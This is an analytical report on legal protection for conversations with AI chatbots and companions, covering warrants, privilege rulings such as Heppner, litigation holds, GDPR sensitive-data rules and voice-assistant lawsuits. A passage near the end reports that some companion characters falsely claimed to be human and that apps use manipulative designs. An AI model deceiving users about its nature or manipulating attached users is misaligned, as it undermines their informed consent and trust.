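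OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier but still a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users, according to Waldvogel and De Vynck. The number could grow quickly if courts accept reverse-prompt warrants, under which a provider must identify everyone who entered a particular prompt. The 2025 warrant was for only one account. Investigators did not know whose it was, so they identified it by what the user had typed and how ChatGPT had replied. Pfefferkorn infers that OpenAI could probably search for many accounts the same way, although its policy requires a request to identify the account unambiguously.

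Google's experience with geofence warrants, which police use to identify everyone who was near a certain place, suggests how reverse-prompt warrants might develop. Geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants Google received, until Google changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. Pfefferkorn, writing before the Supreme Court heard *Chatrie*, a geofence case, doubted that any outcome would settle the question for AI. The stakes are high for companion users because police could use a reverse-prompt warrant to identify everyone who had asked a chatbot about abortion pills.

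The Act also generally bars the providers it covers from giving the contents of communications to private litigants without consent. A husband who wants his wife's chats for a divorce would therefore normally have to demand them from her. It is less clear how this restriction works when the provider is a party to the lawsuit.

### *United States v. Heppner*

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. He had lawyers but also consulted Claude on his own initiative. He entered information that included things his lawyers had told him, and used Claude to produce reports on his defence strategy and the factual and legal arguments he might make. When FBI agents searched his home that November, they seized devices holding about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers said he had created the documents in order to talk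 with them and had later shared the contents with them.

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan held that the prosecutors could read the documents. He gave three reasons for rejecting attorney-client privilege:

1. Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff thought this alone settled the matter, and added that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship".
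2. The exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.
3. Heppner did not use Claude to obtain legal advice, which it disclaims giving. Rakoff found this a closer question, and suggested that the answer might have been different if a lawyer had told Heppner to use it.

Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that it did not apply, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the documents and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time. Heppner was convicted of securities fraud and wire fraud in May.

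Rakoff's first reason would also defeat a claim of psychotherapist privilege for chats with a companion, even if the companion is labeled a therapist. His second reason depends on the provider's privacy policy, so it might not apply to a service that could not read its users' chats.

Roth and Wexler argue that Rakoff applied the wrong test. Under *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 appeals court decision about an accountant, privilege can cover a conversation with someone who is not a lawyer if it is "necessary, or at least highly useful" for consulting one. The client can choose that person, as when someone brings an interpreter to a meeting. Privilege might therefore cover a client's conversation with a chatbot that he used to organise his story for his lawyer. They also point out that the law requires clients to take reasonable steps to keep a secret, but not to study the fine print of an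 online service. Their argument on work product is that the federal rules expressly cover documents that a party prepares himself.

They accept that Heppner might have lost anyway, because his exchanges may not have been necessary. Curl and Kshirsagar's *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (2026) also calls the ruling flawed. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling's treatment of privilege. Roth and Wexler partly agree with that title, since they reject the popular comparison between a chatbot and a notepad. People consult a chatbot to learn things as well as to record their thoughts.

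Their approach would still leave most companion chats unprotected. They give the example of a client who tells his lawyer that he robbed a bank and then writes the same thing in his diary. Privilege covers the conversation but not the diary. Confiding in a companion is usually closer to keeping a diary than to preparing for a meeting with a lawyer.

### Rulings since *Heppner*

Other courts have disagreed with Rakoff about work product. On the day he announced his decision, a federal court in Michigan ruled in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that a woman representing herself did not have to hand over her ChatGPT conversations. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, she had argued that she used ChatGPT as a drafting tool and that her opponents could not discover her thought process. A federal court in Colorado took a similar view in March.

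In a Texas business dispute, the judge read the disputed chats privately, then held that a non-lawyer does not necessarily give up work-product protection by sharing information with ChatGPT (Foley & Lardner, *Texas Business Court Weighs in on Discoverability of AI Prompts*, 2026). But a Massachusetts judge refused to protect documents that a man's girlfriend had made for him with ChatGPT without his lawyer's involvement (New England Biz Law Update, 2026).

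All these rulings concern people preparing for a legal dispute, so they would not help a woman who told an AI companion, a year before anyone thought of suing, that she had stopped taking her lithium.

Courts have not recognised a privilege for what people confide in a chatbot, TechSpot noted in its account of the *Post*'s findings. Laura Abelson, a law professor interviewed by Waldvogel and De Vynck, thinks they are very unlikely to do so without legislation. Prosecutors already cite emotional conversations with chatbots. An indictment accusing a Pittsburgh man of harassing 11 women describes his use of ChatGPT as a "therapist" and "best friend", according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the 'Haters,' Indictment Says*.

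Providers can also use chats in court. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI after he died by suicide at 16. OpenAI argued that they had quoted his conversations with ChatGPT selectively, and it gave the court the full transcripts. PolitiFact reported that the company filed them under seal, which keeps them from the public.

### How a litigation hold defeats deletion

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The *Times* and other news organisations wanted ChatGPT's logs, partly to look for people using the chatbot to get around their paywalls. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete. This duty to keep possible evidence is called a litigation hold. *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy* (Lubbe and Epstein, 2025) explains what the order meant for people who had been using ChatGPT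 as a therapist.

OpenAI's 30-day deadline for erasing deleted chats has an exception for legal obligations. Suppose that on 20 April 2025 a woman deleted a chat about her lithium. It disappeared from her account at once, but OpenAI had until 20 May to erase its own copy. If that copy still existed on 13 May, when a legal hold took effect, OpenAI had to keep it, even though she had nothing to do with the lawsuit that led to the hold. OpenAI also had to keep any chat she deleted in July.

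OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) said the hold covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans or business customers whose contracts meant OpenAI never stored their data. Consumers therefore had less protection from the hold than many companies. OpenAI said only a small legal and security team could access data kept under the hold.

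The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats on 26 September 2025. But OpenAI agreed to keep the chats it had already preserved under the earlier order, with no stated end date. The main exception is for chats sent from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, which OpenAI can now erase. The stipulation gives no reason for the exception, but it is probably due to European data protection law.

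A hold applies only to data that still exists, so the order could not recover chats that people had deleted in, say, January, which OpenAI should already have erased under its 30-day limit. But for the 136 days after the order, the limit gave users no protection. Christakis notes in the second part of his study, published in June 2026, that preservation requests in criminal investigations can likewise override both the delete button and temporary chat.

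### The 20 million logs

OpenAI later handed over 20 million conversations. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, they dated from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded deleted and temporary chats, so the deleted chats from the hold were not among them. OpenAI removed identifying details, but the firm notes that it is unclear how thoroughly.

The news organisations had first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. OpenAI offered to search the 20 million and supply only those involving the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected this in November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. The court also ordered OpenAI to give the same logs to the plaintiffs in a related class action, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025).

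ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported that Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a precedent about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls were wiretapped, because they had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, he also pointed to the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing order that limits disclosure to outsiders.

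The safeguards justify the disclosure better than the comparison with wiretaps does. People who choose to tell ChatGPT something have not chosen to tell a newspaper's lawyers, a distinction drawn in the theory of contextual integrity. But the lawyers receive the chats without names and may use them only within the case, so each user faces a much smaller risk than R.K.C. did.

OpenAI complied with the order. On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs, for a total of 108 million. They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Such claims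 give any provider that expects lawsuits a reason to keep chats longer than it needs them. At the start of November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

### Should conversations with an AI be privileged?

Three weeks after the hold began, Sam Altman proposed an "AI privilege" and wrote that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". OpenAI had an interest in this, since a privilege could have helped it resist the newspapers. But people do take problems to chatbots that they might otherwise take to a professional, and many of them could not afford one. EFF adds that without privacy protections people may be afraid to ask for help with problems such as escaping an abusive relationship. Federal judges can recognise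 new privileges without legislation, as the Supreme Court did in *Jaffee*.

Critics of a legal privilege for chatbot conversations can point to the evidence that courts would lose, as well as to chatbots' lack of professional duties. A man charged with two murders in Florida allegedly asked ChatGPT "How would they find out" after it told him that something he had described sounded dangerous, according to ABC 17 News. An exception for conversations that further a crime might cover some cases like this.

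Courts would also find it hard to decide which chats qualify. People use the same chatbot for recipes, homework and confessions, and the law professor Ira Robbins doubts that courts could sort so many conversations by purpose. Roth and Wexler warn that a broad privilege might tempt people to run unprotected material through a chatbot to hide it. And a privilege would not stop companies from selling chats or using them for advertising and training.

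The *Jaffee* argument that privilege encourages people to speak frankly is harder to apply to chatbots because people already confide in them without it. A *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations found users discussing their emotions and sharing medical information, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Washington Post Analysis Shows We Are Talking Too Much* (2025).

The benefit of a privilege comes from the relevant disclosures that people would not make without it. But the privilege may also prevent courts from using some or all of the disclosures that people would have made anyway. If people confide just as freely either way, a privilege deprives the courts of a lot of evidence and encourages almost nobody to speak.

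However, today's openness may not last. A lawyer for the Missouri student said that such conversations contain thoughts people "don't believe anybody else is going to see". As more chats turn up in court, people may become more guarded, and $D_0$ would fall. An experiment could test this by telling some randomly chosen users that courts can obtain their chats and comparing what they write with what other users write. Without such evidence, the argument that a full privilege is needed to encourage disclosure is weak.

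Some scholars instead defend privilege on grounds of dignity, arguing that people facing legal trouble need at least one person they can safely talk to. This argument doesn't depend on how much people disclose, but it concerns a trusted human adviser and would have to be extended somewhat to cover an AI companion.

A narrower protection seems easier to defend. A judge could require anyone seeking intimate chats to show a real need for them, and could read them privately first, as the Texas judge did. The Court in *Jaffee* rejected case-by-case balancing because it thought uncertainty would silence patients, but that objection is much weaker if companion users confide anyway.

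Christakis also favours adapting existing law over replacing it. He examines four ways a conversation can reach outsiders: the provider's own reports to police, government demands, civil discovery and data breaches. His main finding is that memory, logging and personalisation make a chatbot more useful but also make its records easier to search, demand and steal. His 19 recommendations therefore combine better policies with technical designs that stop the provider from reading chats, such as the WhatsApp mode Meta launched in May 2026. A provider without a readable copy has little to give a court, but it also cannot notice when a user is in danger. The police could still read whatever remained on the user's phone.

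## How do rules on sensitive personal data apply to companion memory?

European data protection law can stop a company from holding a chat at all, while rules on warrants and discovery decide who can obtain a chat the company already holds. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever they are based, and the UK kept a nearly identical version after Brexit. A company needs a legal basis under Article 6 to store personal data or do anything else with it. The basis is usually the person's consent, a contract with the person, or the company's "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the person's. For special-category data, the company must also satisfy Article 9.

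### The ban and its exceptions

Unless an exception applies, Article 9 bans companies from processing genetic data, biometric data that identify someone, or data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban also covers data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The table applies the ten exceptions, in order, to a companion that stores the sentence "I stopped taking my lithium".

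| Exception | Could it cover the companion's memory? |
|---|---|
| (a) Explicit consent | Yes, if the user gives valid consent for that purpose |
| (b) Employment and social security law | No |
| (c) Vital interests | Only if she is incapable of consenting |
| (d) Non-profit political, religious or similar bodies | No |
| (e) Data she has clearly made public | No, because the chat is private |
| (f) Legal claims and courts | Only as far as a claim requires it |
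| (g) Substantial public interest | Only if EU or national law provides for it |
| (h) Health or social care | Only under a professional bound by secrecy |
| (i) Public health | No |
| (j) Archiving, research and statistics | Not for remembering a user |

Article 9 has no exception for contracts or legitimate interests. A provider can argue under Article 6 that it has to store what users say because they signed up for a companion that remembers, but that argument does not lift Article 9's ban on storing their health data. In practice, the provider of a commercial companion therefore needs users' explicit consent.

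Safety flags are harder to fit within the exceptions. The vital interests exception in *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* applies only where someone is "physically or legally incapable of giving consent", and a person typing about suicide can usually still answer a request for consent. A national law could authorise such flags under the exception for substantial public interest.

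### What counts as explicit consent

The GDPR does not define explicit consent. According to *What are the conditions for processing?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explicit consent must be opt-in, specific, unambiguous and freely given, like any other consent. The person must also give it in a clear statement, for example by ticking a box beside the words "I agree that this app may remember what I say about my health". Typing a health fact into a chat does not meet this standard, and neither does continuing to chat after a warning that ChatGPT may remember sensitive information.

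Claude's practice of leaving health topics out of memory until the user accepts a notice comes closer to meeting the rules on sensitive data. But the notice covers only the memory. The chat log contains the same disclosure, and keeping it there also requires an exception to the rules. Because the provider collects the disclosure as soon as the user types it, it would have to ask for consent before the first conversation, when the user knows least about what she will eventually confide.

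Consent is generally not freely given if a company makes a service conditional on consent to something the service does not need. This may be why Google's rule tying Gemini's memory to training did not apply in the European Economic Area or the UK. Users must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

### Limits that apply even with consent

Purpose limitation requires a company to specify why it collects data and bars it from using the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. *AI Companions* (2026), a review of five apps by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found that Linky and Nomi claimed a right to use personal data for "any purpose", which does not specify a purpose. Replika's policy treated AI training as necessary for its contract with the user. The researchers doubted this, because Replika can serve customers without training on their chats. Even if the contract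 argument were valid, it would not satisfy Article 9's conditions for using sensitive data.

The GDPR's storage limitation principle requires a company to erase or anonymize personal data once it no longer needs them for their purpose, but it sets no fixed time limit. This makes the principle fairly weak against companion providers, because a provider can say its purpose is to remember the user for as long as she keeps her account. The separate duty to keep data accurate may achieve more in some cases. For example, if a companion has stored that a user has a persistent cough, the provider should update or delete that memory once the cough is gone.

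The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has set a firmer limit for advertising. In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), it held in 2024 that a social network may not use all the personal data it has gathered to target ads without any time limit or distinction between types of data. A companion provider that let every old memory influence its ads would face the same objection.

Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default. A company must build the data protection principles into its software, and its default settings must use only the data that each purpose needs. A companion that saves health facts unless the user turns this off is hard to reconcile with the rule on defaults.

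Users can also demand a copy of their data under Article 15, which the company must normally provide within a month. This includes what the company has inferred about them, so ChatGPT users in the EU should be able to get their derived profiles even if the standard export file leaves them out. Article 17 lets a user demand erasure if, for instance, she withdraws her consent and the company has no other legal basis for processing the data. That right covers backups and any reviewers' samples from which someone could still reasonably identify her, although the company may keep what it needs for legal claims.

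### When a system infers a sensitive fact

A companion may infer that a user has bipolar disorder without her saying so. Whether Article 9 covers such inferences depends largely on Court of Justice rulings about very different products.

Lithuania required people in certain publicly funded posts to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including partners' names. In C-184/20 (2022), the Court held that publishing a partner's name could amount to processing special-category data, because a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. Article 9 refers to data "revealing" some matters, such as political opinions, and data "concerning" others, such as health. The Court declined to read this difference in wording as requiring a more direct link between health data and the person's health.

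In C-252/21 (2023), the Court applied this reasoning to Meta, which linked people's Facebook accounts to their visits to other websites and apps. The ban applies even if the information revealed is wrong or the company was not trying to learn it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban.

C-21/23 concerned a pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. Advocate General Szpunar, the Court's adviser, thought that the customers' order details were not health data (Fratini, 2024). The Court disagreed in October 2024. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription medicines and the GDPR*, order details count as health data if they link the medicine and its use to an identifiable person, with some probability that the medicine is for that person. Härting's *The handling of sensitive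 data in online shops* describes the Court's reading of Article 9 as extremely broad. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch is more critical, and says the Court justified its decision with the "all-purpose weapon" of aiming for a high level of protection.

If buying a medicine can reveal a health condition, asking a companion about lithium doses very probably can too. The rules would also protect a woman who writes about her brother's medication if the companion's memory wrongly recorded his diagnosis as hers. The provider could not defend itself by saying it never intended its software to diagnose anyone. Companion chats mix intimate disclosures with ordinary topics such as recipes, and a provider that cannot separate them may have to treat the entire chat log as special-category data. Under this test, the share of ChatGPT memories containing such data could well exceed the 7% that Dash and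 colleagues reported.

If Article 9's ban is read so broadly that a faint hint gets the same treatment as a diagnosis, providers have little reason to handle the diagnosis more carefully, and users face more consent requests. Even this broad reading may not cover loneliness or a divorce.

### A partner with HIV

A user might tell her companion, "My boyfriend Daniel tested positive for HIV in May", and the companion might save "Boyfriend Daniel has HIV". Garimella's analysis of ChatGPT memories suggests that such cases are common.

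The diagnosis is Daniel's health data, although he has never used the app. In *Lindqvist* (2003) the Court of Justice held that a church volunteer had processed health data by mentioning on a web page that a colleague had injured her foot. Daniel's first name is probably enough to identify him, because the account shows whose boyfriend he is. The sentence is also the user's own data, because it reveals something about her sex life and suggests she may have been exposed to the virus.

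The user can give explicit consent for what the sentence reveals about her, but only Daniel can give it for his diagnosis. No other exception seems to apply, since he has not made his diagnosis public, he is capable of consenting, and the companion is not a clinic. The user does nothing unlawful, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities, but that exemption does not cover the company that provides the companion.

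Read literally, this would prevent the provider from keeping even the chat log. It would also cause problems for every email service whose customers write about a friend's illness. The EU law that preceded the GDPR avoided this result by normally treating the sender of a message, rather than the company carrying it, as responsible for the personal data in it. A provider could make a similar argument about a log kept only for the user to reread, but it is much weaker for a saved memory, because the provider's software picked out Daniel's diagnosis, recorded it as a fact and will use it to shape later replies.

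A recent ruling also makes it harder for companies to blame their users. In *Russmedia* (C-492/23, December 2025), a user posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The Court held that the website should have checked the advertisement for sensitive data before publishing it, and refused it unless the poster was the woman herself or had her explicit consent. A private memory does far less damage than a public advertisement, so a court might not require the same checks for companion memory.

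The provider probably cannot lawfully save the diagnosis as a memory without Daniel's consent. But asking him for it would reveal that his girlfriend had told the app about his illness. If Daniel asked for a copy of his data, the provider would have to search other people's disclosures for his name and work out which Daniel each of them meant. The provider could avoid these problems by not saving the diagnosis, though his girlfriend would then have to explain it again whenever she wanted support. A memory that she stored on her own phone, and that the provider could not read, would be much easier to justify.

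### The Italian case against Replika

The best-known European decision about a companion app concerned legal basis and age checks, not the rules on sensitive data. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the US company behind Replika, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It later found that, until that order, Luka had identified no legal basis for processing users' data and had no age checks, although it claimed to exclude minors. datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros* reports these findings and adds that Luka's newer age checks still had several flaws.

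The Italian Data Protection Authority's *AI* (2025) announced the €5 million fine on 19 May 2025, along with a new investigation into how Luka trains the model behind Replika. The notice describes an appeal against the decision as pending. The EDPB's *AI*, a summary by the board of European data protection regulators, adds that the authority ordered Luka to comply with the GDPR, and lists the articles Luka had infringed. These concern lawfulness, transparency, data minimisation, the company's general responsibilities and data protection by design, but do not include Article 9.

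A fitness app with no legal basis for processing personal data and no age checks could have received much the same fine, so the decision gives little guidance on whether a companion may remember a user's depression, and for how long. The investigation into training may be more informative because it covers the legal basis for using data at every stage of the model's life cycle.

The fine also does not seem to have brought Replika's policies into full compliance with the GDPR. The AI Accountability Lab found in 2026 that Replika said it relied on consent for marketing but later described the choice as an opt-out. The GDPR requires consent to be opt-in, so the lab considered this consent invalid.

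### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, which would have undone much of the case law on inference. The final proposal left the definition unchanged (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). But it added an exception to Article 9's ban on processing sensitive data, covering the development and operation of AI.

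The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft from the body that represents member states, shows how the exception might work. A developer would have to take measures to avoid collecting special-category data and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model, the developer would instead have to keep the data from appearing in the model's output or reaching outsiders. The exception would not apply where the developer needed the sensitive data for its purpose.

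A companion that remembers a user's illness to support her needs that information, so under this draft its provider would still have to get explicit consent. It is less clear whether training on her chats would also require it. A provider could say that it trains on chats to improve the model's general command of language, and that the health data in them are incidental. That would be hard to believe from the provider of a companion app, which knows that users discuss sex and depression and presumably wants the model to respond well when they do. The EU's data protection bodies asked for clearer limits on the exception, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

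On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on the Digital Omnibus (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and would allow sensitive data to be used in AI training with new safeguards. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that companies could also train on personal data on the basis of their legitimate interests, while people would keep a right to object.

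noyb's *AI* (2026), from the campaign group led by the lawyer Max Schrems, calls the plan "digital expropriation" and warns that companies could train on chats people wrote long ago. The warning about old chats is reasonable, since people who confided in a chatbot years ago had no chance to take the new rule into account. But noyb goes too far in saying that the text would remove almost all restrictions. A legitimate interest satisfies only Article 6, so a company that wanted to train on someone's account of her depression would still need an exception under Article 9.

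The Omnibus could also affect people's requests for access to their data. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. This might have applied to the volunteers who requested their ChatGPT histories for the study by Dash and colleagues. The February draft would instead require the company to show that the person intended to abuse the right.

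None of these changes is in force. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026), and Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament can negotiate a final text with the member states only after that.

### Health data in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 9, and HIPAA does not cover most companions. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, comes closest to filling the gap. It covers information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health, and explicitly includes health information that a company infers from other data using machine learning.

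| | GDPR | Washington | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering the user's own illness | Explicit consent | Consent, unless a service she requested needs it | No consent needed, but she can limit some uses |
| Remembering Daniel's illness | Daniel's explicit consent | Daniel's consent | No consent needed, but he can limit some uses |
| Selling the information | Explicit consent | Signed authorisation that expires after a year | Allowed unless the person opts out |
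| Private lawsuits | Yes | Yes | Mostly limited to data breaches |

The Washington law is more permissive than the GDPR in that it lets a company collect health data without consent when it needs the data to provide a service the person has requested. Someone who signs up for a companion with a memory has arguably requested such a service. But the exception applies only to data about the person who made the request, so it doesn't cover what the user discloses about her boyfriend, Daniel. The two laws therefore treat the user's lithium use differently but reach much the same result on Daniel's HIV status.

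Washington's rule on sales would offer less protection in a case like Character.AI's. Its definition of selling excludes data transfers in a bankruptcy or takeover if the buyer complies with the Act. Users could still demand that the buyer delete their data, including from backups, which a company must clear within six months.

California lets its residents tell a company to use their sensitive information only for limited purposes, such as providing the service they expect. This right applies only if the company processes the information to infer characteristics about the person. OpenAI's US privacy policy uses very similar wording to describe how the company uses sensitive data. However, a memory system that turns a remark about lithium into "has bipolar disorder" seems to infer a characteristic. If so, users should be able to limit how the company uses the result.

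The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices nationwide. In 2023 it settled a case against BetterHelp, an online counselling company that had asked new customers about topics such as depression and suicidal thoughts and promised to keep their information private. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp then shared customers' data, including email addresses, with Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo. Recipients could tell from an email address alone that its owner had sought therapy. The FTC's reasoning resembles the Court of Justice's reasoning about medicines, but the FTC applied a consumer protection law that does not list sensitive categories.

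BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million, without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC's order bans it from sharing health data for advertising, even with customers' permission. The order also requires BetterHelp to get express consent for many other disclosures and to adopt a schedule for deleting data. But it binds only BetterHelp, and because it was a settlement, it set no court precedent. It also would not stop a companion provider from using intimate memories to select ads on its own service.

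### Whether consent means much to an attached user

Most of these rules rely on consent, and companion apps are designed in ways that weaken it. According to the AI Accountability Lab, Replika's diary feature prompts users to talk about particular subjects. Linky, Paradot and Replika score the "relationship" and unlock new features as the score rises. The lab's researchers found 276 manipulative design features across five apps, although they could not confirm how strongly these affected users.

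Some companions also mislead people by claiming to be human. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips describes asking several of them in November 2026, and characters on Character.AI, Nastia and Kindroid said they were. She and her colleagues regard companion services as experimentation on people who have not consented. That may be too sweeping for an adult who chose the app and understands how it works, but a person who believes she is writing to another human has not given informed consent to a company's use of her words.

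Better warnings are not enough to fix this. Christakis cites the European Data Protection Board for the concern that companies shift responsibility onto users by telling them not to share sensitive information while the product keeps inviting it. A request for consent could also exploit the relationship, because a user may find it difficult to refuse when a companion she loves asks, "May I remember this about us?"

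The objection is stronger against training and advertising than against memory itself. When a user agrees to let a companion remember her illness, she can see the effect in its replies and change her mind, and many of the disabled users whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed welcomed being remembered. A rule that ignored her consent would take this away from her to protect her. When she agrees to training or advertising, she cannot see what happens to her words, gets little in return and may be unable to undo it. Consent is therefore a reasonable basis for memory, if the provider asks in a plain settings screen and not through the character, but a poor one for secondary use. Her consent also gives Daniel no protection.

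## What did lawsuits over voice assistants and other listening devices establish?

When Americans sue a company over how it handled a private conversation, they often rely on consumer protection law or laws against wiretapping. Most of the relevant cases concern voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant. These assistants are meant to start recording after they detect a wake word, such as "Hey Siri", but many owners have found that they sometimes record when nobody has said it.

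Most of these cases settled, meaning the companies paid without a court deciding whether they had broken the law, so later plaintiffs cannot cite the settlements as precedent. A jury verdict decides who wins, but Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping* points out that trials don't set precedent either. A judge's ruling on a legal question has more influence, although other federal trial judges can disagree with it.

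| Case | Practice challenged | Result | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Amazon* (Alexa) | Keeping children's recordings indefinitely and failing to delete them | Settlement and court order, 2023 | $25 million penalty |
| FTC case against Ring | Staff watching customers' videos | Settlement and court order, 2023 | $5.8 million in refunds |
| *Lopez v. Apple* (Siri) | Accidental recording and human review | Settlement, approved in 2025 | $95 million |
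| Google Assistant class action | Accidental recording and human review | Settlement, awaiting final approval in August 2026 | $68 million |
| *Garner v. Amazon* (Alexa) | Accidental recording, retention and deletion | Ruling in March 2026; three people's wiretap claims continue | None so far |
| *Frasco v. Flo Health* | Meta's code collecting answers about periods and pregnancy | Jury verdict against Meta in 2025; the other defendants settled | $59.5 million from the settlements |

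### Keeping recordings and failing to delete them

In 2023 the US government accused Amazon of violating the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which protects data about children under 13. Amazon saves a recording and a transcript of each request to Alexa, according to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. The government alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely by default, although COPPA lets a company keep them only as long as it reasonably needs them for the purpose it collected them for. Amazon had also told users they could delete recordings, but it sometimes failed to delete them and did not say so. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids Privacy Violations*.

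Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and to delete any child's profile that nobody had used for 18 months, unless a parent asked to keep it. It also has to delete recordings on request and describe its retention practices accurately.

Adults have had less success. In *Garner v. Amazon*, people who had registered Alexa devices argued that Amazon deceived them by keeping their recordings indefinitely. Judge Robert Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington rejected this argument in March 2026 (*Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Amazon had repeatedly disclosed that it kept recordings and used them to improve its services, and he held that a company does not deceive people about a practice its policies describe.

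Judge Lasnik was willing to assume that Amazon had misled users about deletion, because it kept the transcript after a user deleted the audio. But none of the plaintiffs claimed to have tried to delete anything. They also offered no evidence that they had read the disclosures they called misleading, so they could not show that the disclosures had caused them any loss. The plaintiffs have since asked him to reinstate the claim, and Amazon opposed the request in May 2026, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

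The two Alexa cases came out differently mainly because COPPA limits how long a company may keep a child's data regardless of what it tells the parents, while general consumer protection law mostly punishes companies for not doing what they said. Under Lasnik's reasoning, a companion provider that openly says it keeps adults' chats forever faces little risk from a deception claim.

A provider whose delete button does less than users expect is at greater risk. Suppose a woman deletes the chat in which she said she had stopped taking her lithium, then finds that the companion still remembers it. Unlike the Alexa plaintiffs, she has tried to delete what she disclosed. She would still have trouble suing under the Washington law used in *Garner*, which requires an injury to "business or property", because distress alone does not normally count. OpenAI could also point out that its help pages tell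 users to delete the chat and the memory separately.

### Staff access and orders to destroy models

In 2023 the FTC alleged that Ring, Amazon's doorbell and home security camera company, had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, and that one employee had viewed thousands of recordings of women from cameras in places like bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million in refunds, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Amazon will pay $25 million in FTC child data-privacy fine*. Because Ring settled, no court ruled on how much access a company may give its staff. The allegations are still a useful warning for companion providers, several of which reserve the right to let staff read chats without saying how they limit that access.

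The FTC's order also required Ring to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. If a company only has to delete the recordings, it keeps the product it built with them. Engineers cannot easily remove one person's contribution from a trained model, so the company has to discard the model or retrain it without the data. The FTC had imposed the same remedy on WW International in 2022.

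The Alexa order is weaker. According to the FTC, once a customer asks Amazon to delete voice recordings, location data or a child's information, Amazon cannot use that data to create or improve any "data product". Neither the FTC nor the Justice Department describes any duty to destroy speech models that Amazon had already trained on the recordings.

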